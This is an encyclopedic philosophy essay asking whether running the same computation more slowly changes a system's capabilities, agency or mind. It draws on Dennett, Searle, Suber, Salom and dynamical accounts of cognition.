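# Does slowing an intelligent system's computation change its capabilities or agency?

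## What it means to run the same computation more slowly

The same computation can run on very different physical systems, such as silicon chips, nerve cells or, in principle, a crowd of people passing notes. Some of these systems are extremely slow, which raises a question in the philosophy of mind and agency about whether an intelligent system would lose anything by running more slowly. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Daniel Dennett compared two systems that run the same program, one about a million times more slowly than the other. He pictured the slow one as beer cans tied together with string, an example borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could give a machine a mind. Dennett granted that the two systems have the same capabilities in one sense, but argued that only the fast one could guide a body through the world.

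At a millionfold slowdown, the beer cans need about 11.6 days to do what the fast system does in one second. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper behind the Turing test, Turing (1950) imagined a machine that paused for about 30 seconds before adding two five-digit numbers. If that machine ran a thousand times slower, the sum would take eight hours and twenty minutes. If it ran a million times slower, the sum would take 347 days, and an hour of its thinking would take 114 years, longer than most human lives.

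An algorithm is a procedure defined by its steps and their order, not by how long each step takes. In long division, for example, the steps include writing a digit and bringing down the next one. An implementation is a physical system whose changes of state carry out an algorithm. On the philosopher David Chalmers's definition, quoted in *Beyond Formal Structure* (Miłkowski, 2011), the system's causal structure must mirror the computation's formal structure.

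The slowdown factor is how many times longer each step takes than in the original implementation. If a computation needs N steps of t seconds each, the original finishes in N × t seconds and a version with slowdown factor k finishes in k × N × t seconds. The number and order of the steps stay the same. Relative speed, by contrast, compares the speed of a system's processing with the speed of the events it must deal with. A driver's relative speed falls when she is drowsy, because her processing slows, and also when she accelerates, because events on the road reach her faster.

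The mathematics of computation leaves out durations. A Turing machine, the abstract device that Turing (1936) introduced in *On Computable Numbers*, has a tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, a finite set of internal states and a table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the operation to perform and the next state. The table determines the order of the steps but not how long each one takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, one could build the same abstract machine from silicon, from slower vacuum tubes, or from still slower pulleys and levers.

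Some critics take this as a reason to reject computational theories of the mind, since real thinking happens in time and often very fast. The usual reply is that a theorist can add how long each stage lasts, and the abstract model then yields predictions about timing. Miłkowski places timing in the implementation and insists that psychologists need it, because two procedures may give identical answers but take different amounts of time. Slowing every step by the same factor would change the absolute times but preserve the evidence in their ratios, so a problem that took twice as long as another would still take twice as long.

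Functionalism supports the idea that the beer cans might have a mind. It holds that causal roles determine which mental states a system has, whatever material fills those roles. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury causes that makes its owner wince and want it to stop. Computational functionalism makes the stronger claim that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind. One can accept functionalism but reject this stronger claim. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels of functional description, from outward behaviour to the interaction of organism and environment, and computation is only one of them. Changing the speed leaves the computational description the same, but it may greatly alter how organism and environment interact. Whether a functionalist thinks the beer cans could have a mind will therefore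 depend partly on which level she thinks matters.

Computational functionalists also rely on medium independence, the claim that a computation can go on in any material with enough distinguishable states and the right transitions between them. In a reply on The Brains Blog to critics of their book on physical computation, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini give the example of Morse code, which works in any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses. In *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, also on The Brains Blog, Piccinini contrasts such cases with mousetraps, which can be built in many ways but have to deal with mice. His point is about materials, but it also applies to time. A Morse message with week-long dots is still the same message if its dashes are longer, whereas a mousetrap that takes a week to close won't catch mice. Much of the dispute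 about slow minds is over whether a mind stays the same when slowed, as the message does, or has to keep pace with its surroundings, as the mousetrap does.

Chirimuuta (2024), in *the case against medium independence*, disputes that signalling in the brain is medium-independent. She quotes Anderson and Piccinini's claim that a medium-independent system may have components "of any size at any temporal scales" so long as they can vary in the required ways, and finds it completely implausible for biological cognition. She argues that evolution made information processing efficient by exploiting whatever physical properties cells happened to have, so the properties that carry the code can't be cleanly separated from those that don't. Anderson and Piccinini answer that every implementation depends on its medium, but that the computation it carries out may still run elsewhere. The dispute matters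 for Dennett's pair because he stipulates that one program accurately describes both systems. If Chirimuuta is right, perhaps no program captures everything that matters in a brain, and beer cans that followed one would not be a slowed-down brain. This objection is that the beer cans fail to copy the brain, and it would apply however fast they ran.

### Five kinds of slowness

The word "slower" runs together at least five situations, and what is true of one is often false of another.

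In a uniform slowdown, a system and its environment slow by the same factor. For example, a computer game character runs on the same processor as the streets around it, so moving the game to a machine with half the speed slows both equally. Their relative speed stays the same, and the character dodges as many obstacles as before. Only an outside observer whose clock hasn't slowed could detect the change. Dennett describes a universe in which the events that matter unfold a hundred times more slowly, where an intelligence could slow by the same factor and lose nothing.

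In chess by post, the position does not change while a player thinks, so someone who spends a month on a move can pick the same reply as someone who spends a minute. The questioner in Turing's imagined test likewise waits for the answer to his sum. Experimenters can create this condition with a paused clock, where the environment holds still while the agent computes. In these cases, the delay may frustrate whoever wants the answer, but it does not make the answer worse.

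A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs half a second to decide to brake travels 15 metres before she does anything. If her thinking were slowed by a factor of a thousand, she would travel 15 kilometres. The experimental equivalent is a live clock, under which the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. The slowed driver also sees a different stretch of road when she next looks up, so her next steps start from different inputs. Her run of the algorithm soon has little in common with the fast driver's, even though the algorithm is the same. Under a paused clock or uniform slowdown, the slow system passes through the same states as the fast one, apart from chance differences.

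A deadline limits what a slowed system can do even when nothing else around it changes. The questions on an exam stay the same, but someone collects the paper after three hours. A candidate slowed by a factor of ten gets through a tenth of the steps in that time, and one slowed by a factor of a thousand gets the equivalent of 10.8 seconds of thought at the original pace. The effect depends on the task. The candidate slowed tenfold might still answer three of thirty short questions, but would write only the opening lines of one long proof. Dennett mentions weather models that even the largest supercomputers of the 1980s could not run in time for a useful forecast. In what engineers call real-time computing, a result counts as correct only if it arrives at the right time, and that standard fits the forecast, the exam and the car.

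A system can also stop and start again. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by hand, and Turing observed that such a person could leave the work, forget all about it and resume later by following a note of instructions. He then imagined a computer who did only one step at a sitting and wrote a new note each time. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine the state of the calculation. Turing introduced the note as a physical substitute for the worker's "state of mind", but it also shows that the gap between two steps can be any length. A different person could do each step, so a crowd of people passing notes could carry out the same calculation.

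Regular pauses can slow a computation as much as slower steps do. A machine that performs each step at full speed and then rests for 999,999 times as long is a million times slower overall, and it passes through the same sequence of states as a machine whose every step is slowed. The two differ physically, because signals in the pausing machine travel at their usual speed while it runs. In *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), the philosopher Peter Suber imagined both arrangements: a knob that turns down the speed of a brain's electricity and chemistry, and an intelligent machine that someone switches off and on every few seconds and then asks whether it noticed anything unusual. The practical effect of a pause depends on the surroundings. A chess program that stops overnight between postal moves loses nothing, but a self-driving car that stops computing on a motorway is even worse off than the slow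 driver.

### Changes that often come along with slowing

Slow systems in thought experiments usually differ from the original in more than speed. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing device: which outputs it gives for which inputs, what algorithm produces those outputs, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. Strictly speaking, slowing a system changes only the hardware level.

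Changing a system's algorithm can look from outside just like slowing it down. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, use two sorting methods to show that different algorithms can compute the same function. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. To sort a million items, bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. If comparisons take up most of the time, merge sort would still finish about 25 times sooner on a machine a thousand times slower. A late answer is therefore poor evidence that a system is executing each step slowly.

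Thought experiments also tend to replace parallel processing with serial processing. Suppose a million clerks each update one unit of a network at the same moment. A single clerk who does all the updates in turn takes a million times as long. This accounts for the whole of Dennett's factor, though no clerk has worked any more slowly. More than speed has changed, because events that used to happen together now happen one after another. The two arrangements may compute the same function, but Miłkowski points out that they differ in causal structure, and systems with different causal structures can break down in different ways. Campero and colleagues note that theorists usually define algorithms as bare transitions between states. Anyone who makes timing, parallelism or synchrony essential to consciousness therefore departs from the letter of computational functionalism, though arguably not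 from its spirit.

Distance is a further complication. Suber imagined redoing the brain's exchanges by carrying pennies at walking pace between pails that stand light years apart. Walking one light year would take over 200 million years. Spreading a system's parts out delays the messages between them, which is why fast chips need short paths. The work inside each part may go as fast as ever, so no single slowdown factor describes the result. But one could slow a compact machine without moving any of its parts, so someone who doubts the pail example may be objecting to the distance between the pails rather than to the slowness.

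### Four questions and three positions

Four questions remain about a system that really has slowed down. The first is what it is capable of, both in working things out and in acting against a moving world or a faster rival. The second is whether it is still an agent, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. The third is whether a very slow or widely scattered implementation is the same system, or the same mind, as the original. The fourth is whether, if the original had experiences, the slow version has them too, and what happens to their subjective duration, the time they seem to last to the one who has them. Answering one of these questions need not settle the others. For example, the beer cans might prove every theorem that the fast computer proves but never catch a ball, and this would leave open whether they feel anything.

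Philosophers have taken three broad positions on such cases. Some hold that the same computation gives rise to the same mind at any speed. Others hold that intelligence depends on keeping up with the world, and that a system too slow for the events around it lacks something a mind needs. A third group objects to spreading the computation over many separate parts, such as a whole nation acting as one brain. They hold that such an implementation is not the same system as the original, even if it follows the program exactly.

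## The view that speed makes no difference to a mind

Computational functionalists can argue from three premises that a slowed mind would still be the same mind:

1. A system's mental states depend only on the computation it carries out.
2. Its states, and the rules that lead from one state to the next, make a computation the one it is. How long the steps take makes no difference.
3. Slowing every step by the same factor leaves the states and rules as they were.

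If all three are true, the slowed system carries out the same computation as the original and has the same kind of mind. Its particular thoughts will match the original's only if it also gets the same inputs at the same steps.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, rejects the first premise. He argues that a program specifies how a machine manipulates symbols by their shape. Thoughts have meaning, and manipulating symbols this way doesn't guarantee that they mean anything to the machine. His objection doesn't depend on speed. According to Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, he insists that speed is "strictly irrelevant", since a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Dennett also rejects the first premise, at least for intelligence, which he thinks depends partly on how fast the surroundings change. Anyone who thinks that consciousness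 depends on what Chandaria and colleagues call the organism-environment level would reject the premise too.

A theorist who thinks that timing is essential to consciousness rejects the second premise. But slowing every step equally preserves the ratios between durations, so it preserves synchrony and rhythm. To rule out the slow version, she needs a requirement in absolute time, such as that one signal must follow another within ten milliseconds. Critics of scattered systems can accept all three premises, because a nation passing notes differs from a brain in many ways besides speed.

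According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that even extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness.

### A simulated person in a simulated world

The argument is easiest to assess for a system with no contact with the outside world. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, Salom (2020) considers an android named Data that behaves just like a human being. Salom first has a computer control the android's body remotely, then replaces the body and everything around it with a simulation. He states as a lemma that the computer running such a closed simulation "can be arbitrarily slow", reasoning that those inside can perceive the passage of time only by comparing one simulated event with another.

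Let s₀ be the starting state of the whole simulation, including Data, the door and any clocks on the walls. The program applies a rule F that turns each state into the next, so s₁ = F(s₀), s₂ = F(s₁), and so on. F does not depend on how long the computer takes to run a step. A computer that performs a million updates a second therefore goes through the same states in the same order as one that performs a single update a year, provided that both use the same random numbers if the program needs any. Data's clocks are part of these states, so they show the same time at each step on both machines.

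Salom imagines a display that refreshes every tenth of a second of simulated time, and supposes each refresh takes a thousand years, a slowdown factor of about 300 billion. An hour of Data's life would take 36 million years, but in each frame he would be doing just what he did on the fast machine.

The lemma establishes that speed makes no difference to anything Data does, remembers or reports. It leaves open whether speed changes what he feels, and his testimony can't settle the question because the program determines what he says. He would cry out at the same step even if the slow version felt nothing. Salom assumes that classical physics is enough to explain both how the brain works and how consciousness arises. He then argues that, on this assumption, two agents who react to the world and describe their feelings in the same way must have the same general level of experience. Someone who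 thinks that experience depends on the physical rate of events in the brain will reject this reasoning, but can still agree that the two simulations pass through the same states.

Salom uses the lemma to show how strange a purely classical account of consciousness would be. He reasons that if speed doesn't matter, a wind-powered wooden machine could run Data's simulation by writing Xs and Os in the sand, and Data's pain would have to occur somewhere on that beach. He then has the machine write each new state on a fresh row, which leaves a complete record of the calculation. Finally, he replaces the part that calculates each row with one that copies it from an earlier run. The sand moves as it did before, so he concludes that the copying must produce as much experience as the calculating did. A classical brain would then have no more power to produce experience than the writing of a certain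 very long number. Salom thinks the most likely explanation is that classical physics isn't enough to account for consciousness.

A functionalist can accept that the slow machine could be conscious but deny that the copier could be. If someone changed one mark in the latest row, the calculating machine would work from the changed mark, and its later rows might differ. The copier would go on reproducing the old record. Salom grants that the two are not computationally equivalent, but replies that in a classical world there are only movements of sand and wood, and these are the same in both cases. The dispute is over whether it matters what a system *would* have done in other circumstances. Most functionalists think it does, because a state's causal role includes how it would respond to different inputs. For them, the absurdity of a conscious copier is no reason to doubt that a slow computer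 could be conscious.

The lemma doesn't apply to a system that receives input from an unslowed world, because the slow version, like the slowed driver, gets different inputs. Suppose Data had a real body and took in the scene a hundred times a second. A door that swings shut in half a second would give him 50 chances to notice it and move his hand. If he ran a thousand times slower, he would take in the scene only once every ten seconds. He might see the door open in one update and closed on his finger in the next.

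Recording the scene and playing it to him in slow motion would restore the missing 49 images. His states would again match those of the fast version until he decided to pull back his hand. But he would decide as much as eight minutes after the real door had closed, and from then on a recording couldn't show him the effects of his own movements. Slow playback works for a lecture, which goes the same way whatever the listener does, but it fails wherever events depend on a prompt response, as they do in real-time computing.

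### Turning down the speed of a brain

Suber imagined a knob that slows the brain's electricity and chemistry. He asked whether turning it would make a mind fade steadily, like a light bulb, or cut out at some point, like an engine that splutters and dies. He also wondered whether both kinds of mind were possible.

If a mind stops existing below some critical rate, something must set that rate. Suber suggested that it might be a constant of nature, or that it might depend on something physical in the system, such as the distance between the points that exchange signals. A constant of nature would be hard to explain. If the threshold were a thousand exchanges a second, a brain at 1,001 would have a mind and a brain at 999 would not, though both would go through the same steps and produce the same speech. A threshold that depended on distance would be no easier to detect from the brain's speech,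 and a small, slow brain could have a mind while a larger one running at the same rate had none.

A slowed brain could also fail for a more ordinary reason. Nerve cells add up signals that arrive close together, and the charge from each signal leaks away within a fraction of a second. If the knob slowed the signals but not the leak, each signal would fade before the next arrived, and many cells would stop firing. The brain would then have a critical rate that biologists could measure. But it would no longer be going through the same steps, so its failure would not be evidence against the argument from steps. To test that argument, the knob would have to slow everything in the brain equally.

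Suber offered two models of how speed might affect something that emerges from many small events. The first is software, where speed makes no difference because a fast processor and a slow one can run the same program and do the same work. The second is a balloon, which shrinks when the air inside cools and its molecules slow down. Pressure depends on how hard and how often the molecules hit the rubber, so in an ideal gas of fixed volume, halving their speed cuts the pressure to a quarter. If consciousness is like pressure, a slower brain would have less of it. The argument from steps assumes that consciousness is more like the work software does. That assumption needs a defence, because some physical properties of brains depend on speed and others don't.

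However, the balloon shrinks partly because the air outside has not cooled and still presses on it as hard as before. If the molecules on both sides slowed equally, the two pressures would fall together and the balloon would keep its size, apart from the effect of the rubber's pull. The example therefore illustrates Dennett's point about relative speed at least as well as it illustrates a mind that fades on its own.

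Suber came to favour the software model, but only conditionally. A fingertip can't feel the gaps inside its own atoms, and perhaps a mind can't notice the gaps between the steps that make it up. In a note added in 2000, he wrote that if a mind could not notice these gaps even in principle, slowing its computation would leave it "just as sharp, only slower".

He also applied the view to a processing rate of zero. If the rate doesn't matter, it might seem that an intelligent program would have a mind even while its disk lay in a drawer. A defender can reply that the argument concerns only systems that go from state to state. A computation slowed a billionfold still does this and eventually reaches its thousandth step, but a stored program never reaches its second.

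If a mind has no minimum speed, many more things may be candidates for minds. Suber asked about anthills, swamps and the postal service, all of which pass information among their parts. He answered that a mind would need a very particular pattern of exchanges, and that such patterns are so rare that we have no reason to expect one in a swamp. Without a speed requirement, slowness is no longer a reason to deny that the postal service has a mind, but its lack of the right organisation is still a good reason.

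### Whether slowness misleads intuition

Many people feel sure that a very slow system couldn't have a mind, and defenders of slow minds have to explain this conviction away. Searle's Chinese room is the main example. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following rules that identify symbols only by shape, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and he concludes that no computer could understand it just by running a program. The most common reply is that the whole system, including the rule book and the symbols, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

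Suber thinks that much of the appeal of Searle's Chinese room story comes from how slowly the room processes information compared with a brain or a computer. It is hard to believe that anything like a post office could be intelligent. If speed is irrelevant, then Searle has changed a feature of the system that doesn't matter but is especially likely to mislead people.

Douglas Hofstadter made a similar case in his commentary on Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* in the 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*. He described such thought experiments as settings on a machine with five knobs, which control the material of the simulation, how closely it copies the brain, its physical size, the kind of "demon" that carries out the steps, and the demon's speed. In the Chinese room, the demon is a man who performs one operation every few seconds. At three seconds each, a billion operations would take 95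 years. Hofstadter remarked that it is very hard to identify with a Chinese speaker who answers once a century. The man works at a familiar pace, so readers see the situation from his point of view.

Hofstadter used an example from the philosopher John Haugeland to show what happens at other settings. A woman's nerve cells can no longer pass signals, but a tiny, extremely fast demon triggers each cell exactly when a signal should have arrived. According to Hofstadter, Searle accepted that she still thinks, because her neurons keep the right causal powers and merely need some help. Hofstadter then enlarges the brain to the size of the Earth and has a human-sized demon work at human speed. He argues that if she could think before, she should be able to think now. Searle might answer that cells the size of buildings couldn't have the chemistry of real neurons, but that would attribute the brain's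 failure to its chemistry rather than its slowness.

The Churchlands' luminous room is an analogy from physics. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light and declares Maxwell refuted. Maxwell could reply that the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but at a frequency about 10¹⁵ times too low for anyone to see. A magnet that moves back and forth once a second makes waves 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of green light are about half a thousandth of a millimetre long. The critic's observation is correct, but it shows nothing about what light is. The Churchlands argue that, in the same way, the apparent lack of understanding in Searle's room can't show that symbol manipulation never amounts to understanding.

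They use the analogy only to discredit Searle's inference. They agree with him that the room understands no Chinese, but they attribute this to the way it processes information. In their view, a brain's power comes from huge numbers of simple units working in parallel, and a system that follows a rule book one step at a time has the wrong structure. They don't think slowness alone rules out thought. If the populations of more than 10,000 Earths copied all the connections in a brain, they write, the default assumption should be that this "large, slow, oddly made" brain would think.

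The analogy can be used both for and against the view that speed is irrelevant. Electromagnetic waves can have any frequency, but only some frequencies are visible. Similarly, a slow system might go through the same kind of process as a fast one and yet lack understanding or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of the debate includes both conclusions. Maudlin and the psychologist Steven Pinker hold that slowness may only make people unwilling to call something understanding, while Dennett holds that it can mark a real difference between the room and a fast computer.

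Searle rejected the analogy. He argued that physicists explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical powers beyond producing the next step of a program. In his view, the comparison with light fails if the Churchlands mean the abstract program, because it has no physics to discover. The comparison may hold if they mean the machine that runs the program, but then the machine's physical features matter to the mind. This contradicts what he calls strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is by itself enough for a mind.

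Critics reply that Searle leaves out a third option. A running computer is a causal system, and a program describes how its physical states depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a parody by Chalmers: recipes are mere symbols, symbols aren't enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The parody shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that minds are like cakes in this respect.

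Searle's dilemma is stronger against one defence of computational functionalism, which is that the Chinese room is too slow to understand Chinese but a fast computer running the same program would understand it. Anyone who argues this admits that the program isn't enough for understanding, since both systems run it. A consistent computational functionalist has to say that the slow room also understands Chinese if it runs the right program, even though that sounds odd.

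### Slower steps and different steps

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers should ask how efficiently a computer can solve a problem, as well as whether it can solve it at all. His argument is compatible with the idea that speed is irrelevant to the mind, because complexity theorists don't usually measure efficiency in seconds. As *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains, they count the basic operations an algorithm performs and ask how the number grows with the length of the input.

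By this measure, a slowed algorithm is as efficient as before. If it needs n² operations for an input of length n, it still needs n² when each one takes a million times longer. The practical effect varies widely between algorithms. In a fixed amount of time, an algorithm that needs n operations can handle an input only a millionth as long as before, and one that needs n² can handle an input a thousandth as long. An algorithm whose work doubles with each extra item can handle only about 20 fewer items, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Complexity theory therefore gives no support to the idea that slowing a system changes its algorithm, though a user may still find the slowed system useless.

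A giant lookup table is the reverse case, because it could be very fast but would work in a completely different way. Such a table might list every possible question of up to 100 characters, with the answer a certain person would give. With an alphabet of 30 characters, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A table for whole conversations would be larger still. If the table could exist and a machine could find the right entry quickly, it might answer sooner than the person, but it would do so without going through any of the person's reasoning.

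Anyone who thinks that only the answers matter has to accept that the table has a mind. The argument from steps doesn't require this. It implies that a brain slowed a millionfold has a better claim to be the same mind than a table that replies instantly, because only the brain goes through the original steps. Emulation, in which one computer imitates another, also preserves the steps. Hofstadter notes that, by a theorem of Turing's, any general-purpose digital computer can emulate any other, and that outsiders will notice a difference only in speed. The emulator may take thousands of small steps for each step of the machine it imitates, but the imitated steps still happen in their original order.

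Someone would also have to fill in the table, and the obvious way is to run the original program on every possible question. In an update to the post announcing his essay, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the point that even an efficient program able to pass the Turing test might exist and yet be intractable to find. The argument from steps assumes the system already has the program, so it leaves open whether a slow system could ever have found or learned it on its own.

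The table raises a difficulty for the second premise. A programmer could turn a reasoning program into a table gradually, by storing the result of one small calculation, then another, until nothing remained to calculate. People do something similar when they memorise that seven eights are 56. Each change looks like an ordinary improvement in efficiency, and there is no obvious point at which the program stops following the same steps. A defender of the argument therefore has to say how closely the steps of two systems must match for them to count as carrying out the same computation. A uniformly slowed system would count on any answer, because it still carries out even the smallest steps of the original.

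## The view that intelligence depends on keeping pace with the world

Dennett wrote *Fast Thinking* as a reply to Searle, to separate two propositions that he thought people confused. Searle's proposition (S) is that no program by itself could produce mental states that are about anything. Dennett's proposition (D) is that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" of a normal human being. A robot that behaved exactly like a person would refute (D) but not (S), because Searle thinks such a robot might still understand nothing. Dennett wasn't convinced that (D) was true, but he defended it as a serious possibility to show that a brain's material could matter to a mind for an unmysterious reason, because it might be the only material fast enough.

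Dennett starts from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that no such being could exist, because a brain needs rich connections and a flat surface doesn't allow them. Connecting each of five points to every other takes ten wires, and on a flat surface at least two of them must cross. Dennett accepts the geometry but argues that such a brain is still possible. Wires can cross as roads do, if the signals take turns, and mathematicians have shown that a universal Turing machine can exist in two dimensions. The Flatlander's brain could therefore have any number of connections, but its signals would have to wait at the crossings. A signal that waited a thousandth of a second at each of a thousand crossings would arrive a second late.

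Whether a one-second delay matters depends on how quickly the environment changes. Dennett says that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out the relevant parts of a changing environment in time to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is. A Flatlander could cope with the delay in a slow-changing world, but not in one with quick predators.

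Dennett then applied the same reasoning to real brains. They use all three dimensions, so their signals do not have to wait. They also work in parallel, and he thought that a machine doing one thing at a time could not recognise patterns or search a memory quickly enough, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light. He also considered whether brains might have to be made of living cells. If the molecules inside each neuron do some of the computing, a chip that simulated them might be too slow, since its parts would be larger than the molecules. Dennett took this idea from the biologist Jacques Monod, but he also reported the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás's objection that chemical signals spread through a cell so slowly that they would waste all the time the molecules had saved. He judged the argument from molecules "inconclusive at best".

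The hardware figures in the essay are out of date. Dennett cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. Supercomputers reached that rate in 2008 and 10¹⁸ in 2022. Dennett was ready to bet a considerable sum that anything as quick-witted as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it, and the gap in raw speed no longer supports that bet. Faster computers don't refute (D), though, because nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to do a brain's work. Dennett's argument about the beer cans doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

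### What the slow twin lacks

The beer cans run the same program as the fast computer, so Dennett can't say that they have the wrong program. His case rests on the fast computer's ability to guide a body. He writes that this ability is why we may call the fast computer "literally a mind" while "withholding that honorific from its slow twin".

He adds that no critical speed creates a mind. Speed matters because a system that is too slow can't take part in the right exchanges with its surroundings. "Slowing down the outside world", if that made sense, would have the same effect as speeding up the beer cans. His view therefore avoids the difficulty Suber raised about a constant of nature, because the required speed depends on the events a system has to deal with.

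Dennett compares people who ignore this requirement to an imaginary defender of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The defender insists that programmers could write the right software, but admits that it would run a thousand times too slowly. A long-range missile flies for about half an hour. If the software needed ten minutes at the proper speed, the slowed version would produce a perfect interception course almost a week after the missile had landed.

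Searle could accept all this and say that it has nothing to do with minds. In his view, a robot might steer itself through the world perfectly and still be a "total zombie", with no mental states at all. Dennett answers that the causal powers Searle describes would make no difference to any behaviour, including events inside the body, so nobody but their owner could find evidence of them. Dennett ties mind to control because he thinks internal states get their meaning from what they do. He says the right program running on "a suitably fast machine" is enough for the only kind of meaning there is.

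One of Dennett's concessions seems to conflict with his verdict on the beer cans. He says that if AI researchers wrote the right program but no computer could run it fast enough to be useful, the engineers would be crushed, but the scientists could still claim to have "uncovered the essence of mentality". If the program captures that essence, it is hard to see why a slow run of it would not be a mind. Dennett might reply with a comparison to flight. A hummingbird's wing that beat once an hour could have the right shape and stroke, and someone could learn from it how hummingbirds fly, but it wouldn't lift the bird.

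### Internal and external rates

Suber replied that Dennett's argument concerns only the external rate, the speed a creature needs to survive in its changing environment. There may also be an internal rate, the speed at which the creature's parts must exchange information for there to be a mind at all. Dennett had written elsewhere that consciousness seems, from the inside, like a light that is either on or off, and Suber describes the internal rate as whatever turns the light on. Suber likes the idea that intelligence is a relation between an organism and its environment, but thinks that something in the neurons must already resemble intelligence for the organism to act successfully.

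Suber also noticed that Dennett's argument helps the defenders of slow minds. If only relative speed matters, there is no minimum internal rate, because any computation, however slow, could have an environment slow enough for it. Suber concludes that even his pennies and pails, light years apart, could be an intelligence. By the same reasoning, Dennett's beer cans fail to be a mind only because their environment is too fast for them.

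A mind has to match the speed of its input, which is Dennett's own point about relative speed. Two everyday examples from Suber illustrate this, though they seem to count against very slow minds. Someone who read one word of a book each year would miss the point of it, and a child who got one new building block a month would have no fun with the tower. In both cases the input has slowed down and the person hasn't. A reader normally takes in a word about every tenth of a second, so at one word a year the book arrives about 300 million times too slowly for her. A brain slowed by the same factor might follow the plot without difficulty.

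Dennett's argument may show only that the slow twin can't use its intelligence, not that it lacks intelligence. Sugar in a dry jar is still soluble because it would dissolve if someone added water. Similarly, the beer cans would act intelligently in a slow enough world, without any change to the cans or the string. On this comparison, they have the ability but lack the conditions for using it.

A defender of Dennett can answer that we don't credit a thing with every ability it would have in some imaginable world. A mousetrap that takes a week to close would catch mice if mice took a month to eat a piece of cheese, but nobody would call it a good mousetrap. We judge mousetraps by how well they catch actual mice, and perhaps we should likewise judge a system's intelligence by how well it copes with the actual world.

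Suppose instead that the world speeds up, and a healthy woman wakes to find everything outside her body happening a million times faster than usual. She can't avoid, catch or answer anything. Dennett's phrase "worse than moronic" fairly describes her practical prospects, but she can still remember her childhood, do long division in her head and wonder what has happened to her. Nothing in her brain has changed, so it would be very strange to say that she no longer has a mind. If she still has one, being too slow for their surroundings can't by itself show that the beer cans have none.

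Practical intelligence also varies with the task. The beer cans are too slow to drive in traffic but could still play chess by post. Dennett's argument supports the claim that they lack practical intelligence for most of what happens on Earth. He needs a further premise to show that they aren't a mind, namely that a mind is whatever can guide a body through its actual surroundings, and his opponents deny that premise.

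His view is more persuasive about how a mind gets its contents. A system that had always run a million times slower than normal could never have watched a ball in flight and learned to predict where it would land. The beer cans have states about balls only because they run the same program as a faster system. If states get their meaning from what they do, a system that has always been too slow to deal with balls may have no thoughts about them, even if it has many about mountains.

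### The claim that thinking happens in real time

Two other critics of the computational theory, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port, made the stronger claim that "cognitive processes always unfold in real time" and that models made of discrete steps leave this out. They are dynamicists, who describe a mind as a set of quantities that change continuously and influence one another, as the positions of the planets do. *The Place of Time in Cognition* (Weiskopf, 2004) examines what the claim could mean.

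The dynamicists' favourite experiments suggest that pace can change what a system does as well as how long it takes. Scott Kelso asked people to wag their two index fingers in time with a metronome. At a slow beat, they could move the fingers in step with each other or in opposition. Above a certain rate, one of these patterns broke down and people switched abruptly to the other.

But the metronome was speeding up while the nerves and muscles worked at their usual pace, so the experiment varied relative speed. The equations that dynamicists use make the distinction precise. Let x stand for the state of a system, and suppose that it changes at the rate

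dx/dt = f(x).

If everything in a system happens k times more slowly, its rate of change falls from f(x) to f(x)/k, and only the total time changes, as in Salom's closed simulation. If Kelso's switch came at two beats a second, a person slowed a thousandfold would switch at one beat every 500 seconds.

Now add an environment e that affects the system and changes at its own rate:

dx/dt = f(x, e) and de/dt = g(e, x).

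Dividing the rates of both a system and its surroundings by k leaves their joint path unchanged, but dividing only the system's rate generally changes it. Suppose a lamp swings from side to side every 6.3 seconds, and an eye follows it, turning each second at ten times its remaining distance from the lamp. The eye covers 99.5% of the lamp's swing and stays just behind it. Slowing the eye a thousandfold reduces its coverage to 1% and makes it lag by a quarter of a cycle. Slowing the lamp by the same factor restores the coverage to 99.5%. The mathematics of continuous change therefore agrees with Dennett that a closed system can run at any speed but a system coupled to something else has to keep pace with it.

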